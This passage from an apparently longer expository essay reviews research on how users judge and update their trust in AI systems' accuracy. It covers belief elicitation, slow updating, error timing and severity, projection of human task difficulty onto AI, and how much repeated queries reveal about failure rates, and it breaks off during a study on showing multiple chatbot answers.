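One proposed remedy is to make people say what they expect before they see any evidence. Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023) tried this with scatterplots in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*. They asked 80 online workers about 16 everyday relationships, such as whether programmers with higher incomes have less free time. Half the participants first drew the trend they expected and indicated how uncertain they were, while the screen showed the kind of data their guess implied. Everyone then saw a plot of either 9 or 40 points and described in words what they thought the true relationship was.

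The researchers generated the points, so they knew whether the true relationship was positive, negative or absent. In their simulations, about 37% of nine-point samples were badly misleading, compared with 5% to 7% of forty-point samples. Participants saw misleading small samples at about the rate found in the simulations, but all the large samples they saw suggested the correct relationship.

Participants who drew their expectations first were right 54% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the others. They also reported fewer false relationships: 47% of those they reported did not exist, compared with 54% for the others. The benefit was about the same for misleading and faithful plots, so drawing a guess didn't particularly protect people from bad samples. The design also favoured drawing expectations, because Koonchanok and colleagues had chosen the true relationships to match the average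 guesses of 40 other workers. Prior knowledge was therefore usually correct, and prompting people to use it was likely to help. The same prompt might make people less accurate if they have the wrong idea about an AI system.

Even participants who had stated their beliefs drew the correct conclusion from large samples only 66% of the time. Koonchanok and colleagues suggest that people underestimate large samples or cling to what they already believe. One participant decided that a large sample that clashed with their guess was "wrong in some sense". But participants did far worse when there was no relationship to find, which suggests that the 66% figure also reflects a tendency to see trends in plots that had none.

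A second experiment, with 120 people, tested two additions. One coloured points red if they were far from the trend the participant had drawn, and the other shaded a band in which 95% of future points should fall. Neither had a reliable effect on accuracy, and the share of false discoveries stayed between 45% and 47% in all three groups. Participants did notice sample size, calling large samples reliable more often than small ones, but their conclusions from large samples were no more accurate than those from small samples that happened to point in the right direction.

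The shaded band was a weak test of whether people can use a display of uncertainty, because it shows the scatter of individual points, and most of that scatter remains no matter how large the sample is. For equally scattered data, the band at the middle of the plot is only about 18% narrower with 40 points than with 9. A band for the trend line itself would be about 60% narrower, and would have shown viewers much more clearly that the sample was larger.

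### How fast beliefs about an AI system move

Users of an AI system see its outputs one at a time, rather than all at once as in a scatterplot. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tracked users' beliefs after each answer. Its 240 participants worked with a simulated AI assistant on spotting grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers fixed the assistant's accuracy at 30% on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and varied the order of the tasks. Each participant completed ten trials per task, for a total of 7,200 trials. In each trial, the participant either answered or let the AI answer, saw the AI's answer next to the correct one, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

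To decide whether these ratings moved enough, Biswas and colleagues needed a benchmark. They used the Beta-Bernoulli model, which treats a starting belief as if it came from a number of imaginary past answers. If p0 is the starting belief, S is the number of imaginary answers behind it, and the AI then gives c correct and f incorrect answers, the new belief should be:

(S·p0 + c) / (S + c + f)

Suppose a participant starts the grammar task believing that the AI is right 70% of the time, with S = 10, which is like having already seen seven right answers and three wrong ones. The AI then gets three right and seven wrong, so the participant's estimate should fall to (7 + 3) / 20, or 50%. With S = 2 it should fall to 37%, and with S = 50 only to 63%. Someone whose estimate barely changes may be stubborn or have good reason for a firm belief.

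Biswas and colleagues estimated S by asking participants, before each task, what they would believe after one correct answer and after one incorrect answer. Someone who starts at 70% and would move to about 73% or 64% has an S of 10. The researchers compared each reported change with the change the benchmark implied. A slope of 1 would mean that people moved as far as they should. The estimated slopes ranged from 0.47 to 0.52, depending on how the researchers handled inconsistent answers to the hypothetical questions. With a slope of about 0.5, the person in the example would end the grammar task near 60% instead of 50%.

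The strictest version of this analysis took S only from participants' own coherent answers, so it shows people moving about half as far as they had said they would. They may have reacted too weakly to what they saw, or they may equally have overestimated how much a single wrong answer would sway them when they imagined seeing one.

Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. Participants who finished a task with a rating ten points higher than others tended to start the next task three to four points higher. Those who rated the AI highly after the picture questions thus tended to expect more of it on grammar, where it was wrong 70% of the time. The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task had no detectable effect on starting ratings beyond what participants already believed about it.

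Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over between tasks as an error, reasoning that a rational user would start afresh with an unrelated task. That standard seems too strict. The same assistant did all three tasks, so a user who did not yet know how well it handled grammar could reasonably take some guidance from its other work. How much depends on how strongly a system's abilities are correlated across tasks. The carry-over was misleading in this experiment because the researchers had set very different accuracies for the three tasks.

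Participants let the AI answer more often when they rated it more highly, and less often when they were confident in themselves.

### Ratings that did not move

In August 2026 the same researchers reported a reanalysis of the data in *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). In 67.3% of trials, participants saw whether the AI was right and left their rating unchanged. When the researchers excluded those trials, the slope rose from 0.494 to 0.949, close to the benchmark. The average participant's apparently steady, half-speed adjustment came from averaging many ratings that stayed the same with a smaller number that changed a good deal.

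It is tempting to conclude that people ignore most evidence and learn almost perfectly from the rest. But a rating is only a report of a belief, and people may not bother to report small changes. Take a participant with a starting belief of 70% and an S of 10 who follows the benchmark perfectly in their head but gives ratings to the nearest five. The AI gets five answers right in a row:

| Correct answers so far | Belief | Rating | Change in rating |
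|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 70 | – |
| 1 | 72.7% | 75 | +5 |
| 2 | 75.0% | 75 | 0 |
| 3 | 76.9% | 75 | 0 |
| 4 | 78.6% | 80 | +5 |
| 5 | 80.0% | 80 | 0 |

Three of the five rating changes are zero, although the participant's belief moved every time. The other two are about two and three times as large as the corresponding benchmark steps, even though the participant never overreacted. Selecting only trials where the rating changed therefore selects those where rounding exaggerated the movement. So the slope of 0.949 can't show that people who change their ratings learn at the right speed, and Biswas and colleagues present it only as a description of the data.

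Rounding doesn't explain everything, however. In the table, the rating ends up exactly where it should because the large jumps make up for the missing small steps. The real participants' ratings moved only half as far in total. Participants may have changed their rating only when something important seemed to have changed, they may have grown tired of giving ratings, or they may really not have changed their minds.

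A few participants never changed a rating in any of the 30 trials, which is some evidence that they failed to learn. They began about as far from the AI's true accuracy as everyone else, roughly 30 percentage points, and saw equally surprising results. The others narrowed the gap to 21 points by the end of a task. The participants who kept the same rating clearly didn't do so because it was already right, but they could still have learned something without reporting it.

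### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Users often see a supplier's accuracy figure before they see any of the system's outputs. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied how the influence of such a figure changes once people have some experience of the model. The work predates today's chatbots. In the first of three experiments, 1,994 people predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Some participants were told nothing about the model's accuracy, and others were told it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. All of them saw the same predictions. After 20 rounds, a screen showed them their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

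Before the screen appeared, participants who had read a high figure switched to the model's answer more often. They still did afterwards, but the stated figure accounted for only 1.4% of the variation in switching, down from 6%. In the second experiment, where some participants learned that the model had scored only 55%, stated accuracies of 60% and 90% no longer had detectably different effects. The third experiment compared a wider gap, 50% against 90%, and the stated figure kept some influence even after a poor result.

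It is harder to say whether people revised their estimates by the right amount. A model with a true accuracy of 90% gets 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time, so participants who had read "90%" had little reason to revise it. Those who had read "60%" had more reason, because a model with that accuracy gets 16 or more right only 5% of the time. The supplier may also have tested the model on data that differed from the user's own tasks, in which case a small sample of those tasks deserves more weight than its size suggests.

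Yin and colleagues showed participants the model's "observed accuracy" as a score on a screen. Participants got no feedback on individual predictions and didn't have to keep count. Many also seem to have compared the model's performance with their own, trusting it more if it had outperformed them.

### When an error comes and how bad it is

Real users usually see individual errors, some more memorable than others, rather than an accuracy score. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people a series of 14 images that an AI system had classified, either to find military security risks or to protect children on social media. For most participants, the system made a single error, a false alarm. The error was either mild or severe, and came first, last or somewhere in between.

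Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, after a severe error on the last image. It was 3.35 after a mild error in the same position, so a late error did not by itself destroy trust. All the clear differences between particular groups were in the military setting. When the researchers left out participants who had seen no errors, severity and timing each still affected trust, but the evidence that they reinforced each other became weak.

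If users are judging only how often the system fails, these ratings should hardly have differed, since one failure in 14 is the same evidence wherever it occurs. A user who also cares about harm has good reason to mark down a system for a grave mistake, as one participant did: "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Marking it down because the error came late is harder to justify unless the user suspects that the system is getting worse, and a single late error is poor evidence of that. Ratings may also have differed because people who saw the error last rated the system straight afterwards, while those who saw it first had 13 correct classifications to recover from it.

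This doesn't show that last impressions generally outweigh first ones. Freel and colleagues cite earlier work on robots in which late failures damaged trust more, and another study in which severe errors damaged it more at the start. Some of their own participants said an early mistake put them off but they were later won over.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) compared what people hear about a system beforehand with what they see it do. They recruited 418 people in the UK to judge an AI system that assesses skin lesions for signs of cancer. Five groups received different introductions, ranging from no examples to a demonstration that blurring or rotating an image could change the result. Each participant then saw one of five sets of 15 cases and rated the system after every case. The system's performance varied between sets.

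Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the system's real performance, and the introduction added about 3%. However, the researchers calculated real performance partly from the cases in each set, so this distance would have differed between sets even if every participant had answered "70%". In the unadjusted ratings, the cases accounted for about 6% of the variation and the introduction for about 5%. People did respond to the cases they saw, but probably less than the 31% figure suggests.

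The researchers also found no evidence that people's judgements became better calibrated over the 15 cases, but participants never learned which diagnoses were correct. They saw only the system's scores and highlighted images, and outlines drawn by human experts. Someone who can't tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one could look at hundreds of cases and still have almost no evidence of the system's accuracy.

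### Concluding too fast and updating too slowly

People in these experiments seem both hasty and stubborn. The coin-flip results fit a simple explanation, that people give small samples too much weight and large ones too little. The experiment with the AI assistant doesn't fit it, because people there revised their views too slowly after only ten answers.

A better explanation is that a few results can easily give people an opinion where they had none, but hardly change one they already hold. Tversky and Kahneman's respondents knew almost nothing about the imaginary experiment apart from its result. Likewise, the participants who quickly learned a false link between narrow faces and generosity presumably had no firm view about narrow faces. But people have already heard of AI, and Biswas and colleagues found that those who generally trusted automation started with higher expectations, by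 about eight points for each step on a five-point trust scale.

The studies also measured different things. Biswas and colleagues asked for a best estimate of the AI's accuracy, while someone deciding when to stop testing also has to judge how certain that estimate is. Suppose the manager needs 85% of answers to be good, starts by expecting 80%, and has an S of 10. After ten good answers, the benchmark estimate is 90%. A manager who moves the estimate half as far reaches 85%, which is enough to switch the assistant on. But even under the benchmark, there is a 20% chance that the true rate is below 85%. This manager has changed the estimate too little and still stopped testing too soon, because they ignored the uncertainty around it.

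People may update slowly partly because they are asked for a number after every trial. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people instead judged over 50 trials whether an AI's answer was right, using only the confidence it reported, and found out after each judgement whether they were correct. The AI was overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other. Both groups learned to allow for this, and their accuracy rose from 55–62% in the first ten trials to 87–88% in the last ten. The signal was unusually clear, since an ideal observer could have scored 97%. When the researchers reversed it, so that high confidence meant a probable error, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, again, it seems, because they held a strong prior belief.

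The two findings don't contradict each other, but none of these experiments shows directly that they describe the same people. To find out, researchers would have to ask users of one AI system to estimate its failure rate and give a range around that estimate, and let them choose when to stop observing the system. If the estimates changed less than the evidence warranted and the ranges were too narrow, users would be making both mistakes. If the ranges were suitably wide and users stopped anyway, the reason would have to be how burdensome it was to keep looking or how little they thought was at stake, rather than their intuitions about sampling.

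## From tasks seen to tasks not seen

People with good intuitions about sample size can still apply a large sample to the wrong task. Suppose the shop's staff have the assistant correct the grammar of a thousand emails and find no mistakes in its corrections. The rule of three puts the upper bound on its failure rate for such emails at 0.3%. If a colleague then asks it to plan a business trip, those emails put no bound on how often its travel advice is wrong.

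Generalisation across tasks means drawing a conclusion about one kind of task from outputs on another. Unlike errors due to small numbers, the errors it causes don't shrink as the sample grows. It also differs from relying on an unrepresentative sample because users know that the tasks differ but assume that certain abilities go together, whereas a tester with an unrepresentative sample thinks the inputs are typical. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people made this kind of assumption when they carried their ratings from one task to the next.

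Users have to generalise from the tasks they have seen, because a language model accepts almost any request and nobody can try them all. The accuracy of their generalisations depends on how well their assumptions fit the system.

### The human generalization function

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) set out to measure what they call the "human generalization function". Its inputs are one question, the system's answer to it and a second question, and its output is how strongly a person believes the system will get the second question right.

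Online participants read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The change in their estimate measured how far they generalised. Participants saw only one answer before revising, and the survey didn't name any model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles.

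In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most answers changed nobody's estimate. To avoid collecting thousands of examples with no change, Vafa and colleagues ran the main survey in seven stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its predictions. The survey and a final test set produced 18,972 examples, which heavily over-represent pairs that people generalise between.

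BERT could predict belief changes from the text of the two questions and whether the first answer was right. Given one pair of questions where beliefs changed and one where they didn't, it rated a change as more likely for the correct pair 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule that used only whether the answer was right. So people's generalisations follow a pattern that software can learn. The predicted chance of a change averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. BERT predicted that a right answer about a television sitcom would hardly affect beliefs about arithmetic. It also predicted that a right answer to a simple question about colours would have little effect on beliefs about a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would be more likely to change them.

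### Why a better model could do worse

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. Both get all arithmetic right, but the weaker model can do nothing else. The stronger one also gets multivariable calculus right but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. After trying both, a user might give the weaker model only arithmetic and the stronger one all three subjects. With 100 questions per subject, the weaker model gets 100 out of 100 right and the stronger one 200 out of 300. The stronger model has the lower success rate, although it can do everything the weaker one can. It gives 100 more right answers but also 100 wrong ones, so its user is worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

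To look for this in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on 500 sampled pairs of questions, using BERT to estimate what people would believe. A model scores well if people correctly predict which questions it will get right. The score gives wrong answers more weight for more cautious users. For a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure that its answer is right, each wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one.

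| Model | Relies on it at 50% | At 90% | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, came first at 50% and 90% but last at 99%. This is probably because it answered more of the first questions correctly, which raised people's estimated confidence on the second questions, including those GPT-4 then got wrong.

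The reversal is small, though, and with 500 pairs it could be chance. At the 99% setting, almost all the weight falls on wrong answers, so a score of 0.379 means that people would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it failed, compared with about 61% for Alpaca, a far weaker model. Failing on fewer questions also barely raises GPT-4's score at this setting. It is clearer that people would have been too confident in every model on the questions it failed, and that GPT-4's greater ability didn't make its failures easier to foresee.

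All eight models date from 2023 or shortly before, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement with newer ones. Current models fail on different questions, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's generalisations to change with experience.

### One ability and one scale of difficulty

The colour and chemistry example suggests that people rank questions from easy to hard and expect a system to succeed up to some level of difficulty. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) build a model on this idea. They called it "performance anthropomorphism" in a 2024 version of the paper and now call it "Human Projection".

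In the model, people assume that a system has a single level of ability within a field such as maths. Its chance of success rises with that ability and falls with the difficulty of the task. People also judge what is difficult for AI at least partly by what is difficult for humans:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

Here λ runs from 0, for someone who ignores human difficulty, to 1, for someone who uses nothing else.

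An example shows what such a person learns from one answer. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and a weak one gets 80% and 20%.

| Answer seen | Chance that the assistant is strong | Expected success on another hard question |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 40% |
| Easy question, right | 54% | 42% |
| Hard question, right | 75% | 50% |
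| Hard question, wrong | 33% | 33% |
| Easy question, wrong | 20% | 28% |

Successes on hard tasks and failures on easy ones are the most informative about how a system will do on tasks users haven't seen. Examiners reason in much the same way when they estimate a student's ability. This reasoning goes wrong for an AI system if "easy" and "hard" describe only how difficult people would find the tasks.

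Dreyfuss and Raux wanted to test whether people reason this way even when it misleads them, so they needed a system whose performance couldn't be predicted from how hard people find a problem. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and to people recruited online. They measured each problem's difficulty by the percentage of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right, and its failures were spread about evenly from the easiest problems to the hardest.

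The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on individual problems and 222 others to predict a randomly chosen person's, with a bonus for accuracy. For every ten-percentage-point rise in the share of people who had got a problem wrong, predictions for ChatGPT fell by about three points, roughly half as much as predictions for a person. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. They overestimated its success on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

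Participants also predicted the AI's success on one hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, and predicted again. According to the fitted slope, their estimates rose about 13 points more after seeing it succeed on a hard problem than on an easy one. Their estimates fell about five points more after seeing it fail on an easy problem than on a hard one. Both results fit the model, but Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that similarity may also have contributed to the 13-point difference, because participants were always predicting a hard problem and a hard example was more similar to it.

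### Does experience correct the assumption?

Someone who fully projects human difficulty onto AI can't settle on a policy of using AI for hard tasks and people for easy ones. They would infer that an AI that beats people at the hard tasks has more ability, and so should beat them at the easy ones too.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 117 people, who assigned each of 60 maths problems to an AI or a person and saw whether their choice succeeded. People got 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of both. Participants then chose who should do a final set of ten easy and ten hard problems. When the AI had a name, Morgan, and a human-like logo, 34% of participants gave it all twenty problems. When the same AI appeared as a "black box", 15% did. The best policy was to give the hard problems to the AI and the easy ones to people. It was chosen by 55% of those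 who worked with Morgan and 73% of those who worked with the black box.

So even with Morgan, more than half of the participants ended up with a policy that full projection rules out. Sixty problems of both kinds seem to have been enough to correct many of them. The mistake also made little difference here, since the AI alone would get about 13 of the final 20 problems right and the best mix about 14. In an earlier round with 309 people, the black box again reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but it didn't lead more people to the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to participants misjudging which set of problems people found harder.

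Their field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that matches each question to a library of answers checked by humans. When the match fails, the parent gets a good answer to a different question. The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful replies and then two useless ones, all from real conversations. For half the parents, the useless replies were mistakes a person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat in reply to a question about the best car seat brand. The other half saw stranger mistakes, such as advice on baby food brands in reply to the same question. Other parents had rated the two kinds of mistake equally useless.

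Parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after the strange mistakes than after the understandable ones. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a list of articles, 39% of the parents who had seen strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, 1.3% had used it, compared with 3.3%, or about six people against fifteen. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a strange mistake reveals no more about Dewey than an understandable one, because Dewey's measure of similarity isn't a human one, and that most of its answers are very useful. That is plausible for Dewey, but the parents didn't know how it worked, and a strange answer from an unfamiliar system could be a sign of a deeper fault.

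A later experiment found less evidence that people penalise an AI tool more for failing at easy tasks than at hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, errors on simple diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI more.

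Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of errors if they can see it clearly, much as they accept that a calculator can multiply but not talk. Their participants saw ten results roughly in order of difficulty, which made the pattern easy to spot. The new diagrams also ranged from simple to complex, so participants who had learned the pattern might have bid less on the simple ones and more on the complex ones, leaving the average bid about the same. The result is weak evidence against projection, and it fits the idea that people project less once they have seen where a system fails.

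### Abilities that people expect to go together

Assuming one ability within a single subject such as maths is fairly natural. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) looked at what people assume across subjects. Its 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or a language model. Two thirds of them then saw the real scores. The researchers had matched the two kinds of partner for accuracy on every topic.

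Kelly and colleagues analysed the estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing that explains a score by the test-taker's ability minus the difficulty of the questions. They used it to estimate, from participants' guesses about a partner, how able participants believed the partner was. A version with a separate ability for each topic predicted later guesses better than one with a single overall ability, so people noticed strengths and weaknesses. But they expected an AI's abilities to be much more closely correlated across topics than a person's, although the real correlations were similar for AIs and people. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias.

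One consequence was that participants with a low-accuracy AI partner lowered their estimates on all four topics after the first round of scores, including maths and video games, where their first estimates were already too low. Their estimates for individual topics were still inaccurate after all 16 sets. The language models were small by today's standards, but participants' assumptions about AI in general may have mattered more than which model they saw.

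This seems to conflict with the pilot by Vafa and colleagues, in which most pairs of questions produced no change in belief. But one answer is much weaker evidence than a score out of 12, and rounding may again have hidden small changes. People may also make few connections between individual questions but many between subjects.

### From a hard problem to an easy one

"It solved a hard problem, so it will solve an easy one" is probably the most common inference of this kind. It rests on four premises:

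1. The system solved the hard problem through an ability it can use again, not by luck or by having seen the answer before.
2. The easy problem calls for the same ability.
3. What is easier for people is also easier for the system.
4. A system that succeeds at one level of difficulty nearly always succeeds at lower levels.

Luck and memory are the simplest to rule out, by asking several new hard questions that don't have multiple-choice answers.

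Users find it harder to judge whether two problems call for the same ability. Suppose the shop's assistant correctly settles a dispute about a partly returned order, using the order records and the returns policy. An employee would find it easier to give the opening hours on a bank holiday, but only because employees know them. If none of the assistant's documents lists those hours, its skill with disputes won't help it give them.

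The best evidence that tasks difficult for humans are also difficult for models comes from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing, and checked their measures of difficulty against people's expectations. Models got fewer answers right as tasks got harder for humans, and the correlations were high except for addition in one family of models. So the even spread of ChatGPT's failures in the maths experiment was not typical of models at the time.

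The match is much looser for individual questions. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on word puzzles, found that models missed "data", "toon" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although people find these words easy and they are clearly in the models' vocabulary. Asking a model to rate a question's difficulty may not help either. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, models could identify the hardest problems, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their success. Adding an irrelevant detail hurt performance most on problems the models had rated as easy.

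The fourth premise has the least support. Zhou and colleagues looked for a level of difficulty low enough that people could rely on the models completely, and they found almost none apart from easy science questions for GPT-4. No model in Meta's LLaMA family got 60% right at the easiest level of any task. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected similar failures from newer models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples are hand-picked, so they show that such failures still happened but not how often.

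Some apparent failures on easy questions come from faults in the test. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that mislabelled or badly written questions caused most of the recorded errors on most of the simple benchmarks it examined. After those questions were removed, almost every leading model still made mistakes on almost every benchmark, though far fewer than the original scores implied.

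Even if the first three premises hold, one right answer to a hard question is only weak evidence of reliability. In the earlier example of strong and weak assistants, it raises the expected success rate on easy questions from 88% to 91%, which still leaves about one easy question in eleven wrong.

### The case for generalising anyway

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) is much more sceptical, arguing that there is "no theoretical basis" for expecting success on a benchmark to carry over to different inputs. That is too strict as advice to users, because people can rely on a regularity that researchers have measured even if nobody has a theory of it. One such regularity is the link between how hard people find a task and how often models get it wrong. A manager who took the sceptical view literally would have to treat a thousand good answers about refunds as no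 evidence about how the system would answer a refund question worded in a new way.

Projection is also a sensible starting point for someone who knows little about a system. Dreyfuss and Raux derive their formula by assuming a person who combines a vague idea of what is hard for AI with better knowledge of what is hard for people. The vaguer the idea, the higher λ should be. On this account, people go wrong if they keep relying on human difficulty after they have seen where the system fails. Some of the people who worked with Morgan did this, but most did not.

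How far to trust this default depends on how much harm a hidden failure would do. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes systems with "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error, which can be very good on average and still difficult to use because people can't tell where the holes are. How hard a task is for humans is a fair guide to a system's average performance, but it doesn't reliably show where the holes are. It is good enough for deciding what to try next when someone will read the result, but not for letting the assistant answer customers without review, even on easy questions. Inferring success on easy questions from a hard problem also saves very little work, since any employee can test them directly and mark the answers in seconds.

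## Repeated answers and new questions

A manager who wants more than ten examples can ask the assistant the same question again, which is quicker, or take new questions from the folder of customer emails. Repeating a question shows how much the assistant's answers to it vary. Before switching the assistant on, though, the shop needs to know how well it handles the range of questions customers send, and the manager can learn that by testing it on new ones.

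### What a hundred answers are worth

Suppose the manager draws ten questions at random from the folder and asks each one ten times. The effective sample size is the number of independent examples (single answers to different, randomly drawn questions) that would estimate the failure rate equally well:

effective sample size = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of questions, m is the number of answers to each, and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between questions rather than from chance differences between answers to the same question. If the assistant gets each question either always right or always wrong, ρ is 1 and repeats add no information. If every question has the same chance of a bad answer, ρ is 0 and a repeat adds as much information as a new question.

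With ten questions, ten answers each and a ρ of 0.8, the formula gives an effective sample size of 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 12. The ninety extra answers add about as much information as two new questions would. More repeats would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed n/ρ, which is 12.5 here.

This is because the uncertainty in the average score has two parts. Let B be the variance between questions in how often the assistant answers correctly, and W the average variance between answers to the same question. With n questions and m answers to each, the variance of the average score is (B + W/m) / n. Repeating questions reduces only the second part, while adding new ones reduces both. Medical researchers use the same correction when they assign whole clinics to a treatment, since patients at one clinic tend to be alike. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary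 care patients with type 2 diabetes* gives the formula in that form, with ρ equal to B / (B + W). In the manager's test, each question corresponds to a clinic and its answers to the patients there.

The table shows the effective sample size for a hundred answers, depending on how the manager collects them.

| Questions and answers | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions, 10 answers each | 36 | 18 | 12 |
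| 20 questions, 5 answers each | 56 | 33 | 24 |
| 50 questions, 2 answers each | 83 | 67 | 56 |
| 100 questions, 1 answer each | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An assistant that fails four times in five on one question in eight, and never on the rest, has a failure rate of 10% and a ρ close to 0.8. If it is asked ten random questions once each, it has a 35% chance of answering them all well. If it is asked each of them ten times, the chance of a perfect score is still 26%. With a hundred different questions, the chance would be about 1 in 38,000. A manager who saw a hundred good answers to ten questions and applied the rule of three would put the failure rate below 3%, but a bound of about 20% would be more accurate. The manager couldn't detect this mistake from the perfect score, because ρ can't be estimated from results that never vary.

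### How alike repeated answers are

Values of ρ around 0.8 are realistic. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models attempt 99 recent programming problems five times under each of two prompts. For a typical model, ρ was 0.74, and the values ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. On about 80% of problems, a model passed every time or failed every time. By the formula, the typical model's 495 runs under one prompt gave as much information as about 125 independent ones. Compared with running each problem once, unlimited repeats would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%, and the most variable model's by 23%.

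The same pattern appears when models grade answers instead of writing them. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the correlation between a model's repeated ratings of the same item (ρ) lay between 0.50 and 0.93 across 21 combinations of model and prompt, so ten ratings of one item gave as much information as between one and two independent ratings. This correlation showed no clear tendency to rise or fall with model size.

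These figures depend on the model's settings and the choice of problems. Zhou and colleagues used a low "temperature", the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. At higher temperatures answers vary more, so ρ would probably fall and each repeat would add more information. A test with more problems of moderate difficulty for the model would have the same effect.

Whether repeats are a good use of time also depends on how long a new question takes to prepare. If that is c times as long as one more answer takes, the best number of answers per question is √(c × (1 − ρ) / ρ). Suppose the manager needs 90 seconds to find an email and look up the right answer, then 30 seconds to read each of the assistant's answers. With c = 3 and ρ = 0.8, the formula gives 0.9, so the manager should ask each question once. For programming problems that a team must write and check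 from scratch, c can be far higher, and Zhou and colleagues calculate that five runs per problem would be best when c is about 88. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways to use a fixed number of calls on a standard multiple-choice exam. Asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the calls on new questions first and rewording the prompt once those ran out.

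Repeats are the right choice when the claim is about one input. Hundreds of customers a month will ask "where is my order?" in nearly the same words, so the manager may want to know how often the assistant gets it wrong. For that claim, fifty answers to that question count as fifty examples. Zhou and colleagues show how much the choice of claim matters. Analysts who pool all the runs into one large sample get an interval about half as wide as it should be for performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for performance on those 99 problems.

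### One answer or ten

Chatbots normally show one answer, which hides the variation between answers. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, tested whether showing ten answers would change how people see the system. They recruited 19 people at their university, nearly all graduate students, and gave each one of four questions: who invented the lightbulb, a logic puzzle about siblings, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, or how a senior engineer can keep a healthy work-life balance. Participants saw a single GPT-4 answer, a set of ten answers, and another set of ten in which matching colours marked similar sentences. After each display, they rated their trust in the system, their workload and how human the system seemed.

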